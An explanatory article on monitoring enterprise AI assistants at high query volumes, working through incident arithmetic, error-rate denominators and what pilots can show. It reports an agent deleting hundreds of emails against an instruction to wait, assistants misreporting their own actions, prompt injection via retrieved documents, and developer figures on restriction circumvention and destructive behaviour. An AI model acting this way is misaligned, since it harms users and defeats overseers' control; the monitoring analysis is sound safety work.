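# Reviewing and monitoring enterprise AI assistants at very high query volumes

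## What an internal AI assistant does and how many queries it handles

An internal AI assistant, or enterprise assistant, is software that lets an organisation's employees ask questions and assign tasks in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce text in reply. Unlike a public chatbot, it is connected to the organisation's own documents, so its answers can draw on internal policies, contracts or product data. Many organisations also connect it to email, calendars, support tickets, personnel records or code through software interfaces called tools. These let the assistant send emails, close tickets and change records, as well as answer questions and draft text.

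Employers review and monitor these assistants because language models make mistakes and employees sometimes ask for things the organisation does not allow. Reviewing means having a person examine what the assistant did with a particular request. Monitoring means watching the traffic as a whole, largely with software, for signs of problems. With a few dozen users, one person can do both in an afternoon. Some assistants now serve several hundred thousand employees, and people can read only a small fraction of that traffic.

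### The path of a query

A query is one request from an employee to the assistant, together with everything the assistant does in response. For example, an employee might write, "Move Thursday's budget meeting to next week and send the Lyon team the latest draft." Depending on the query, the response may be a single sentence, or a dozen searches followed by changes in several systems.

The service first combines this request with the organisation's standing instructions for the assistant, the employee's name and role, and the earlier part of the conversation. Some assistants, such as AskHR, which handles personnel matters for IBM's own staff, then route the request. According to UNLEASH (2026), a human resources trade publication, AskHR uses an agent (a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools) to classify what the employee wants and send the request to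 a domain such as compensation.

The next step is retrieval. The model's training did not include the company's files, so the service searches them for passages that match the request and copies the best matches into the model's input. The collections can be large. In June 2026, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, was connecting a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents to the department's assistant. The model receives passages only from sources that someone has chosen to connect. Before staff at the bank JPMorganChase connect a data source, they establish who is responsible for it and whether it contradicts another, as chief analytics officer Derek Waldron explained in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. In the Lyon case, the search has to find the latest draft among, say, five files with nearly the same name.

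The model produces either text for the employee or a tool call, which is a short structured instruction that names an operation and its details, such as the calendar entry to change, the new time and the recipients. Ordinary software, not the model, checks that the account has the necessary permission, carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model bases its next call on that result, and the process repeats until it produces a closing message to the employee.

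An unintended action is something the assistant does that the employee did not ask for or the organisation does not permit, such as deleting, sending, sharing or changing the wrong thing. The error can start at any step in this process. The model may interpret "Thursday's budget meeting" as the whole weekly series and move every meeting in it. The search may return an old draft, or one that includes a salary sheet. The tool call may address an email to everyone in the Lyon office instead of the six people on the team, and the permission check will allow it because the employee is allowed to email the whole office. If the calendar system responds slowly, a repeated call can create two meetings.

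An email or document that the assistant retrieves may contain an instruction, and the model may follow it as if the employee had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The assistant's closing message can also be wrong, because the model generates it like any other text. For example, it may report that six colleagues have the draft when four hundred do. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would miss this error, so reviewers also need the log of the assistant's tool calls.

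### Wrong answers and unintended actions

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, somebody still has to read it, believe it and act on it before it has consequences. Similarly, a draft email has no effect until its author sends it. Needing a person to act is a weak safeguard when errors take a long time to discover. A shop worker who goes to the wrong aisle for hand soap finds out within a minute, but an employee who gets a wrong figure for parental leave may not find out for months. When an assistant takes an action, it has already changed something by the time the employee reads about it. If it transfers the wrong person to another department, the personnel record stays wrong until somebody notices and reverses the change. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that the wrong people have since read.

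An incident is one query in which an unintended action occurred, whether or not anyone noticed. The definition includes unnoticed actions because complaints and error reports capture only what somebody noticed. An incident's severity depends on how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it. A serious incident is one whose harm is large or permanent, such as sending the salary sheet to four hundred inboxes. A duplicate meeting is an incident, but not a serious one. A wrong answer alone is not an incident. However, any assistant, even one without tools, causes an incident if its answer shows an employee a confidential file, because it has shared the wrong thing even though no record changed.

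Employers have mostly started with answering and drafting and added actions later. IBM's AskHR is the clearest case of an assistant that acts. When a manager requests a transfer, AskHR completes it in the personnel system, according to IBM. It handles about 80 automated tasks, including vacation requests and compensation changes, according to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*. JPMorganChase began with LLM Suite, an internal portal to several language models. The bank's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) presents it as a tool for generating ideas and drafting content. By April 2026 the bank had also introduced an Employee Assistant through which staff can "get help and take action across the firm", according to its chief operating officer's *Letter to Shareholders* (Piepszak, 2026).

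Citi (2025) connected its own platform, Stylus Workspaces, to selected bank systems in September 2025, starting with several thousand employees. CIO Dive reports that it was later linked to Jira, a program for tracking tasks. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) states that enterprise AI in general "is moving from assistance to execution", though not at the same pace everywhere. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such systems, but the banks' own announcements also suggest this shift.

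### Documented volumes

Walmart, the American retailer, has published the highest daily figure of these employers. Walmart (2025) reported in June 2025 that its staff's conversational assistant handled over 3 million queries a day and had more than 900,000 weekly users, or about 23 queries per user a week. Workers asked it things like where an item is or when their next shift starts, so it mainly answered questions. Staff had used the system for five years, and the figure predates a generative AI upgrade that Walmart planned for the following months. It is therefore good evidence that a workforce can produce millions of queries a day, but much weaker evidence of how many complicated requests reach a language model.

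The United States Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened its platform GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. Employees use it mostly to get answers and draft text. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes the department's description of the ChatGPT version as centred on chat, files, projects and custom assistants. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, cites a source at OpenAI who describes most military work as routine and heavy on documents. Employees have also built agents on the platform, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that they built 100,000 within two weeks. By May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* put the number in the hundreds of thousands but did not list which systems those agents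 can change.

The Pentagon's user figures depend heavily on how users are defined. DefenseScoop's April report gave 1.2 million "discrete users", a figure that counts each person once, however often they came back. In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, claimed that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That is hard to believe for GenAI.mil, because 1.5 million daily users would send at least 1.5 million prompts (messages typed by users) a day. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports a Pentagon office's count of more than 57 million prompts from the launch to May, an average of roughly 350,000 a day. Traffic was growing, so the daily rate in May was higher than that average, but it would have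 had to reach more than four times the average by June to match Michael's claim.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the department had 1.7 million users at the end of August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more than 2 million in a single week in September but gives no prompt count. Two million weekly users would send about 570,000 prompts a day at two prompts per person a week, roughly the average of the platform's first months, and well over 6 million a day at Walmart's rate of 23 per person a week. The user count alone therefore leaves the query volume uncertain by a factor of about ten.

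JPMorganChase's figures have the same gap. About 250,000 employees had access to LLM Suite in October 2025, and roughly half used it daily, according to CeFPro Connect's *Inside JPMorgan's AI push* (2025), which relays Waldron's CNBC interview. That implies at least 125,000 queries a day. If each daily user sent three queries, the total would be close to 400,000, but three is a guess.

Other employers report far less traffic. Fortune (2026) cites a count from the previous year of more than 6.5 million prompts entered by Citi's staff. MarketScale, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that nearly 2,200 people at the law firm Ropes & Gray now send more than 282,000 prompts a month to the legal AI platform Harvey, up from a few hundred a month sent by 32 people two years earlier.

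| Deployment | Published count | Average per calendar day | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, June 2025 | over 3 million queries a day | 3 million | answers |
| GenAI.mil, December 2025 to May 2026 | over 57 million prompts | about 350,000 | answers and drafts |
| IBM AskHR, 2025 | over 16 million user messages | about 44,000 | answers and acts |
| Citi, 2025 | over 6.5 million prompts | about 18,000, if the count covers a full year | answers and drafts |
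| Ropes & Gray, 2026 | over 282,000 prompts a month | about 9,400 | answers and drafts |

These counts all come from the employers, usually in announcements that celebrate adoption, and they use different units. An employee who needs three messages to explain one request adds three to IBM's total but has made only one query, so counts of prompts and messages probably overstate the number of queries. The arithmetic can also be imprecise. IBM gives its 16 million messages as about 39,000 a day, but dividing by 365 gives nearly 44,000. Volume is also a poor guide to how often an assistant acts. IBM processes nearly 90,000 employee transfers a year, or about 250 a day, which is well under one per cent of AskHR's tens of thousands of daily messages, though AskHR's other automated tasks also make changes.

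### Why nobody can read everything at full volume

No employer in the table has published its volume, incidents and review times together, so the calculations use an invented firm. The firm starts with a pilot, a limited trial with few users before general release, which handles 1,500 queries a day for 20 days, or 30,000 in all. Its full volume, the number of queries a day once the assistant is open to all intended users, is 400,000, a little above GenAI.mil's average up to May. One query in 1,000 leads to an unintended action, which means 400 incidents a day at full volume, and one in 100,000 leads to a serious incident. A person needs three minutes to review a query.

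During the pilot, reading every query takes 75 hours a day. Ten reviewers who each read for eight hours can manage that, and they can still correct a wrongly changed record on the day it happens. At full volume, reading every query takes 20,000 hours a day, which would require 2,500 full-time reviewers. Even at 30 seconds a query, the invented firm would need more than 400 reviewers, and they would have little time to compare a tool call with what the employee asked for.

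Ropes & Gray's growth from 300 prompts a month to the present 282,000 is a real example of the same change in scale. At three minutes each, reading 300 prompts takes 15 hours a month, which a colleague can fit around other duties. Reading 282,000 would take 14,100 hours a month, or about 88 people working full time, one for every 25 users. Ropes & Gray has only a fortieth of the invented firm's traffic.

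If the invented firm opened the assistant to everyone but kept only its ten pilot reviewers, they would review 1,600 queries a day, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Reviewing a single day's queries would take them 250 working days, about a year, and new queries would keep arriving at the same rate, so the reviewers would have to work from a sample.

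## How a small error rate becomes thousands of incidents

The invented firm's rate of one incident in 1,000 queries is an assumption, because few companies publish how often their assistants take unintended actions in daily use. The public evidence consists of reports of single accidents, researchers' tests and a few figures from model developers. Most of those figures concern coding agents, and they use different denominators.

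### What an unintended action looks like

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) Yue had been trying out OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to manage her email. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so, according to TechBriefly (2026). When it deleted emails anyway, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes.

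OpenClaw had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue suspected that her main inbox was too large for it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text, a process called context compaction. The compressed version may omit instructions, such as one to wait for approval. A small inbox rarely triggers compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there were weak evidence of how OpenClaw would handle the main one.

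OpenClaw is a personal agent, but an employee could make the same request as Yue to any workplace assistant that can delete email. That request would count as one query and its outcome as one incident, however many emails were deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is likewise a single entry in a public database of AI incidents, though it covers hundreds of emails. The total number of incidents therefore gives little idea of the damage, so an employer needs to count serious incidents separately.

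### Measured rates

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested how dependably 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic behave as agents. They first circulated the study in February and later added models released as recently as May. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or cancel bookings.

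The models attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail and changed the format of the data. To measure consistency, they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

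All the models had low or modest consistency, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose steadily. Many models also did worse when the same request was worded differently, while simulated technical faults had little effect. In a large organisation, thousands of people phrase the same request in their own way. An assistant may move a meeting correctly for one employee and wrongly for the next, and a query that works in testing may fail the next day.

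Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model check the transcripts for rule violations, such as making a change the customer had not authorised or failing to verify the customer's identity. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. But the test is too small to establish a rate like the invented firm's. Each model attempted 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. At one violation per 1,000 runs, the expected number is 0.13 per model, or about two across all 15 models.

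Model developers can observe far more traffic. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories (records of the steps an agent took on a task), according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI. None triggered an alert of the highest severity.

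Forkast, a news site, reports a much higher figure for GPT-5.6, a family of OpenAI models, with misaligned behaviour in about 0.25 per cent of real coding tasks. It attributes the figure to OpenAI. In the summary of its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI says only that the absolute rates are low. Anthropic has published rates for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that model's system card, lists them per completion, which is a single output of the model, such as one tool call or one message.

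| System | What the figure counts | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | moderate-severity alerts, including tests | trajectories | about 1,000 in tens of millions |
| GPT-5.6 | misaligned behaviour | coding tasks | about 0.25% |
| Mythos Preview, monitored traffic | circumvention of a restriction | completions | under 0.01% |
| Mythos Preview, monitored traffic | unauthorised data transfer | completions | under 0.0002% |
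| Mythos Preview, stress test | destructive behaviour | tests in which the tester wrote the start of the output | 18–25% |

The two sets of figures for Mythos Preview show how much the denominator matters. A stress test puts the model in a situation that invites a destructive action. The rate of 18 to 25 per cent is therefore useful for comparing models (the older Opus 4.6 reached 40 to 48 per cent), but it does not predict how often employees will lose files. The monitoring figures come from ordinary use but include only what the software detected.

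If the invented firm's queries produced moderate-severity alerts as often as OpenAI's internal coding tasks did, the firm would get at most about 20 a day at full volume. At the rate Forkast reports for GPT-5.6, it would have 1,000 cases of misaligned behaviour a day. The firm's 400 incidents fall between these numbers, but neither number measures the same thing as the 400. OpenAI's alerts leave out minor errors and anything the monitor missed. Misaligned behaviour is a different category from an unintended action, and coding agents usually have longer tasks and wider permissions than an assistant that answers questions about parental leave. One in 1,000 is a plausible rate for this example, but an employer would have to measure its own.

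### Volume times rate

The expected number of incidents is the number of queries multiplied by the unintended-action rate. It is an average over many comparable periods, so it can be a fraction.

| Invented firm | Queries | Expected incidents | Expected serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 20 days | 30,000 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Full volume, 1 day | 400,000 | 400 | 4 |
| Full volume, 30 days | 12,000,000 | 12,000 | 120 |

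The assistant's error rate is the same in all three rows. During the pilot it causes three incidents every two days, so the project team can talk to each employee involved. At full volume it causes one roughly every three and a half minutes, day and night. The pilot will probably have no serious incidents, but at full volume one occurs about every six hours. The next section covers what the firm can statistically infer from such a pilot.

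Even a large improvement in the model would leave the firm with far more incidents than it had in the pilot. To return to the pilot's average of 1.5 incidents a day, it would have to reduce its rate to about one in 267,000. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its newer model GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the invented firm halved its own rate, it would have 200 incidents a day, and a doubling of traffic would bring it back to 400.

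Replacing a model can also raise the error rate. OpenAI reports that in agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for. An employer that accepted the update because the newer model was more capable could therefore see more incidents on the same traffic.

Developers can check for such changes in advance. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations that resembled recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. OpenAI used the labels to estimate rates of disallowed content, but warns that the results are imperfect because traffic keeps changing. An employer could similarly replay its own logged queries, as long as the tools in the replay cannot change real records.

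### Longer tasks raise the rate

Even with the same model, the error rate depends on how many steps, such as searches and tool calls, each query takes. If a query takes k steps and each independently has a probability p of going wrong, all k go right with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.01 per cent, or one error in 10,000 steps, and each query takes k = 20 steps, the chance of at least one error in a query is 0.19981 per cent. At the invented firm's full volume, that is about 800 incidents a day. When p is this small, the chance is very close to k times p, so doubling the number of steps almost exactly doubles the number of incidents.

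| Steps per query | Chance of at least one error | Incidents a day at 400,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 40 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 200 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 400 |
| 20 | 0.20% | 800 |
| 50 | 0.50% | 2,000 |

The invented firm's rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to ten-step jobs at this level of accuracy. If employees start assigning 20-step jobs, the firm's incidents double, even though the number of queries and the quality of each step stay the same.

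Mythos Preview's rate of under 0.01 per cent per completion can't be compared directly with the invented firm's 0.1 per cent per query, although it looks at least ten times better. By the same formula, a query with 20 completions could have a rate of up to 0.2 per cent, twice the invented firm's. An employer needs to know how many completions its typical query requires before a developer's rate per completion is of much use.

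The steps in a real query are not independent. If the assistant mistakes one meeting for the whole weekly series at the start, every later call may change the wrong entry. Errors then cluster in a few queries, so fewer queries contain an error than the formula predicts, but those queries do more damage. However the steps depend on each other, the chance of at least one error can't exceed k times the average error probability per step, which is 0.2 per cent in the 20-step example. That limit assumes the average stays at 0.01 per cent, but it may rise in a long task, for example if compaction removes an instruction halfway through.

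An average also hides which queries cause the most incidents. Suppose that 80 per cent of the firm's queries take one step and 20 per cent take 46 steps. The average is still ten steps and the total about 400 incidents a day, but the long queries cause 92 per cent of those incidents. If their share of traffic grew from 20 to 40 per cent, the firm would have nearly 760 incidents a day.

Such a shift is likely. The length of task that an agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Users' habits also change. *Elastic's AI Year in Review* (Blaisure and Juneja, 2026) covers a year of traffic on the AI assistants of Elastic, a search software company. In January 2025, users started 533 conversations about one technical topic, hybrid search, and the average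 session contained about 9,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). By December, the number of conversations had fallen to 180, but the average session had grown to nearly 23,500 tokens because the remaining users asked harder questions. Tokens only roughly indicate the number of steps, and these assistants mainly answer questions. Even so, a rate measured in January would have described a different kind of work from what the assistants did in December.

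### Many incidents from one cause

Four hundred incidents a day may be separate mistakes or the same mistake repeated. Suppose the hypothetical firm gives its employees a template, a prewritten set of instructions, for announcing a new colleague. Employees use it in 1 per cent of queries, or 4,000 times a day, and a fault in the template sends one announcement in ten to the wrong mailing list. If nothing else goes wrong, the firm has 400 incidents a day, or one in every 1,000 queries.

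If one faulty template causes 400 incidents in a day, the overall error rate is the same as for 400 unrelated errors, but the remedy is different. Correcting the template prevents all 400 incidents the next day, whereas unrelated errors have to be corrected one record at a time. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between two equally accurate models, one of which fails on a fixed set of tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. Engineers can find and fix the first model's weak spots, or avoid using it for those tasks. Clustered incidents can therefore be easier to eliminate, if somebody recognises the cluster.

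If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean. With a mean of 400, the standard deviation is 20, and the firm would have between 360 and 440 incidents on about 95 days in 100. Clustering can also make the daily count vary much more than this.

A common cause does not widen this range by itself. If each use of the faulty template fails independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the standard deviation is 19, slightly less than the Poisson value. The range widens when the number of risky queries changes from day to day or when many queries fail together. The variance of the count is then approximately the mean plus the variance of the expected daily number. If employees use the template 2,000 times on half of days and 6,000 times on the other half, the expected number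 is 200 or 600, with a mean of 400 and a variance of 200², or 40,000. Adding the mean gives a total variance of 40,400 and a standard deviation of 201.

The template could also fail "10 per cent of the time" by working on nine days out of ten and failing at every use on the tenth, when the staff directory is incomplete. The average is still 400 incidents a day, but all 4,000 happen on one day.

| Source of the 400 incidents a day | Standard deviation | What the firm sees |
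|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 20 | 360 to 440 on most days |
| Template fails in one use in ten | 19 | 360 to 440 on most days |
| Same template, with heavy use on half of all days | 201 | about 200 or about 600 |
| Template fails in every use on one day in ten | 1,200 | none or 4,000 |

An employer that assumed a Poisson distribution would misread the last two patterns. It would mistake ordinary busy days in the third for an emergency, and in the fourth it could review a week of traffic and conclude that the template was safe. Alarm limits therefore have to allow for clustering.

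Some common causes of error lie outside the organisation. Trout and colleagues state that three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments, and that a defect at one of them could cause losses for many customers at once. The report's corresponding author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the reasoning does not depend on it. A single firm often sends every query to the same model. If an update made that model confuse American and European dates, any query containing a date could go wrong as soon as the update took effect.

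### What the rate divides by

An error rate also looks lower when the same incidents are divided by a larger count. Blaisure and Juneja report that Elastic's traffic for 2025 consisted of 149,432 user sessions, 209,220 conversation threads and 955,020 messages. If one session in 1,000 had contained an incident, there would have been about 149 incidents. That is also about one in 1,400 threads or one in 6,400 messages, and a company could truthfully announce any of the three rates.

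Rates per user are harder to interpret because a few users run most of the sessions. At Elastic, 675 users, or 7.8 per cent, accounted for 79.2 per cent of sessions, an average of about 174 each over the year. More than half of all users had only one session. The figures combine employees with customers, who made up about 30 per cent of the data and typically came with a single problem, so use inside one company may be less uneven. If one session in 1,000 leads to an incident, a person with 174 sessions a year has a 16 per cent chance of at least one incident, compared with 0.1 per cent for a person with one session. The average chance across all users is about 1.6 per cent, which is far from either figure.

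Heavy users also have the most influence on the overall rate per query. Suppose that heavy users at the invented firm make 79.2 per cent of the queries and have learned to phrase them well, so that only one in 2,000 leads to an incident. For the firm's overall rate to be one in 1,000, the occasional users must have a rate of about one in 345, nearly six times as high. An employer looking only at the overall rate would miss the group most in need of help. That rate would also rise if a campaign brought in many more occasional users, even if neither group became more careless.

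Employees may submit some queries only to meet a usage target. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal assistant and fined those who repeatedly missed the target. Among those who used the assistant at all, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Using the text of every query, the researchers counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee that month, and used a language model to identify personal or off-task queries. Together, these made up 31 per cent of the total. The true share of filler may have been higher, because an employee could avoid an exact match by changing a single word.

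Gong and colleagues did not measure incidents, but their figures can be used to illustrate how filler lowers a measured incident rate. If 31 per cent of the invented firm's 400,000 daily queries were filler and filler never caused an incident, all 400 incidents would come from the 276,000 real queries, a rate of one in 690 instead of one in 1,000. When the Chinese company lowered the target to 100, the share of repeated and off-task queries fell to 18 per cent. If the invented firm achieved the same reduction while its real work stayed constant, its measured rate would rise to about one in 840, and the assistant would look less reliable on the dashboard even though the number of incidents had not changed.

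The timing of filler can also distort daily rates. Employees at the Chinese company made about 3 per cent of a month's queries on each of the first workdays and 7 to 8 per cent on each of the last, as they hurried to reach 200. If most of the additional queries were filler, the incident rate per query could fall by more than half at the end of every month and recover a few days later.

The best denominator depends on the decision. To judge how safely an assistant acts, an employer can divide incidents by the number of queries in which the assistant changed, sent or deleted something. If those queries made up 5 per cent of the invented firm's traffic and caused all of its incidents, one in 50 of them would go wrong, which is a poor record for a tool that can transfer staff. To plan how many people it needs for repairs, the employer should use the count of 400 incidents a day, which filler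 doesn't affect.

### Does only the rate matter?

One objection is that the count is alarming only because the organisation is large. The benefits also grow with the number of queries, and the employees who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. On this view, an assistant worth using at 1,500 queries a day is equally worth using at 400,000.

A short calculation supports the objection. Suppose each query saves an average of b hours of work, each incident wastes an average of c hours, and r is the unintended-action rate. The net benefit of N queries is then N × (b − rc) hours. A larger N makes a gain or a loss bigger but can't turn one into the other. In an illustrative calculation, Blaisure and Juneja assume that the assistant saves seven minutes when it generates content. If every query at the invented firm saved that much, the assistant would save about 46,700 hours a day and be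 worthwhile unless the average incident wasted more than 117 hours. Elastic sells the technology behind its assistants, and the seven-minute figure is an assumption, not a measurement. If each query saved only 30 seconds, incidents would cancel the benefit if they wasted an average of a little over eight hours each, which is still much longer than it should take to correct a duplicate meeting.

The comparison with people is also fair in principle. Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically score only a little above 90 per cent even on GAIA, whose designers chose tasks that are simple for humans. The relevant comparison is with employees who do the same job by hand, because wrong answers on a test are not unintended actions. An employer can often find these employees' error rate in its own records, for example by counting corrected transfers from before the assistant was introduced.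 If employees enter one transfer in 500 wrongly and the assistant one in 1,000, stopping the assistant because of its error count would double the number of wrong transfers. This argument applies only to work that somebody would have done anyway. If the assistant makes announcements so easy to send that employees send ten times as many, more can be misdirected even at a lower error rate.

The calculation also assumes that the average query stays equally useful as volume grows, which was not the case in the Chinese company. Some branches adopted the lower target earlier than others, so Gong and colleagues could compare them month by month. The lower target reduced queries by about 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for around nine-tenths of the decline. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 per cent. The sales data cover only eight branches and the mandate was unusually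 blunt, but the result contradicts the idea that more queries always bring more benefit.

Each incident may also do more harm at high volume, because repairs fall behind. If fixing an incident takes half an hour, repairs take 45 minutes a day in the pilot and 200 hours a day at full volume. The ten reviewers have only 80 hours a day between them, even if they stop reading other queries, so they can fix 160 incidents while 240 more join the backlog. After a month, 7,200 wrong records are waiting, and colleagues have begun to rely on some of them. The firm could employ 25 people to do the repairs, a small expense compared with the hours saved. Finding the incidents is harder, because they are scattered among 399,600 harmless queries, far more than the firm's staff can read. Review capacity is therefore a constraint at high volume, but automatic checks can ease it.

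Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to look at the count. The formula lets time saved on one query offset damage done by another, which is reasonable when the damage is a duplicate meeting. But four serious incidents a day could include a salary sheet sent to hundreds of people, and the time other employees save does not help those whose pay was disclosed. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophic failures. Aviation regulators do express their limits as rates, but they set extremely strict ones for extreme harm. Their target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. An employer can therefore base decisions on rates if it sets a separate rate for each level of harm and accounts for the full query volume when choosing it.

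The comparison with human error is also weaker when errors share a cause. Four hundred employees who each occasionally make a mistake will seldom make the same one on the same morning, and a colleague may notice the first before the second happens. A wrong memo from head office can mislead them all, but they still work at human speed and some will question it. A faulty template or model update can affect thousands of queries before anyone has read the first complaint. Yue was watching a single agent and knew what she had asked for, but it still deleted more than 200 emails before she stopped it.

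Whether a growing count is tolerable therefore depends on the type of incident. *1% Error Rate, 10 Million Users*, a blog post on AI failures at scale, suggests accepting errors that are minor, reversible, easy for the user to detect and randomly distributed. Duplicate meetings meet these conditions, so an employer can reasonably let their number grow with traffic. For misdirected salary data, the employer should decide how many cases it could accept a year and divide that number by the queries it expects in a year to get the error rate it needs. If the invented firm could accept one such case a year, it would need a rate of one in 146 million queries or lower. A pilot of 30,000 queries is too small to demonstrate that rate.

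## What a pilot can show about full volume

A pilot measures common incidents reasonably well but rare ones hardly at all. The 30 incidents expected in the invented firm's pilot are enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But only 0.3 serious incidents are expected, so the project team will probably report, truthfully, that there were none.

### The chance of a clean pilot

Suppose each query leads to a serious incident with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n queries pass without one is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the pilot handles 30,000 queries, the firm has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no serious incidents, a 22 per cent chance of seeing exactly one, and a 4 per cent chance of seeing more.

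| True rate of serious incidents | Chance of a clean pilot | Serious incidents a day at full volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 40 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 0.4 |

A clean pilot is good evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, because only one pilot in 20 would be clean at that rate. It hardly helps distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, since a clean pilot is likely in both cases. At full volume, the higher of those two rates would mean four serious incidents a day, and the lower would mean one every two and a half days.

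If a pilot does have a serious incident, scaling up its results gives an overestimate. One incident in 30,000 queries scales up to 13 a day, more than three times the true number. Simple multiplication cannot give the right answer for any result of this pilot, because zero serious incidents implies none a day, one implies 13 and two imply 27.

### The rule of three

After a clean pilot, the firm can still calculate how high the rate, p, could plausibly be. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a pilot would have only a 5 per cent chance of being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

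The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls its origin unknown and traces its first discussion in medicine to 1975. Drug regulators require companies to use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. An employer that wants more certainty can choose another confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small studies. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

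For the invented firm's pilot, the upper bound of 3/n is 1 in 10,000, or up to 40 serious incidents a day at full volume. The true number is 4 a day. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the pilot's results, so a manager who reads it as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

To show that serious incidents occur less than once a day at full volume, the firm would need an upper bound of 1 in 400,000 queries, which takes 1.2 million queries without a serious incident. That is 800 days of the pilot or three days at full volume. An 800-day pilot would span more than one system. OpenAI deployed four successive models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Three days at full volume would expose every employee to the untested assistant, which is one reason to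 open it in stages.

The invented firm's assistant would fail this test anyway, because 1.2 million queries would produce about 12 serious incidents. An assistant that caused exactly one a day would pass only 5 per cent of the time. One that was ten times better, with a serious incident every ten days, would pass 74 per cent of the time. The stricter target of one misdirected salary sheet a year would require 438 million queries without a misdirected sheet, or three years at full volume.

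These figures assume that reviewers recognise every serious incident they read. When a drug study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the firm's reviewers recognise only half of the serious incidents they read, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, or 80 a day.

Complaints are an even weaker basis for calling a pilot free of failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures and found that 53 per cent were silent, meaning that they were discovered only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. A 20-day pilot could be over by then. The percentage is a poor guide to enterprise assistants because Bajaj is a single independent researcher, publicised failures are not a random sample, and the 36 include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting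 system, which is not a language model. Still, a wrongly changed personnel record could plausibly be discovered that late.

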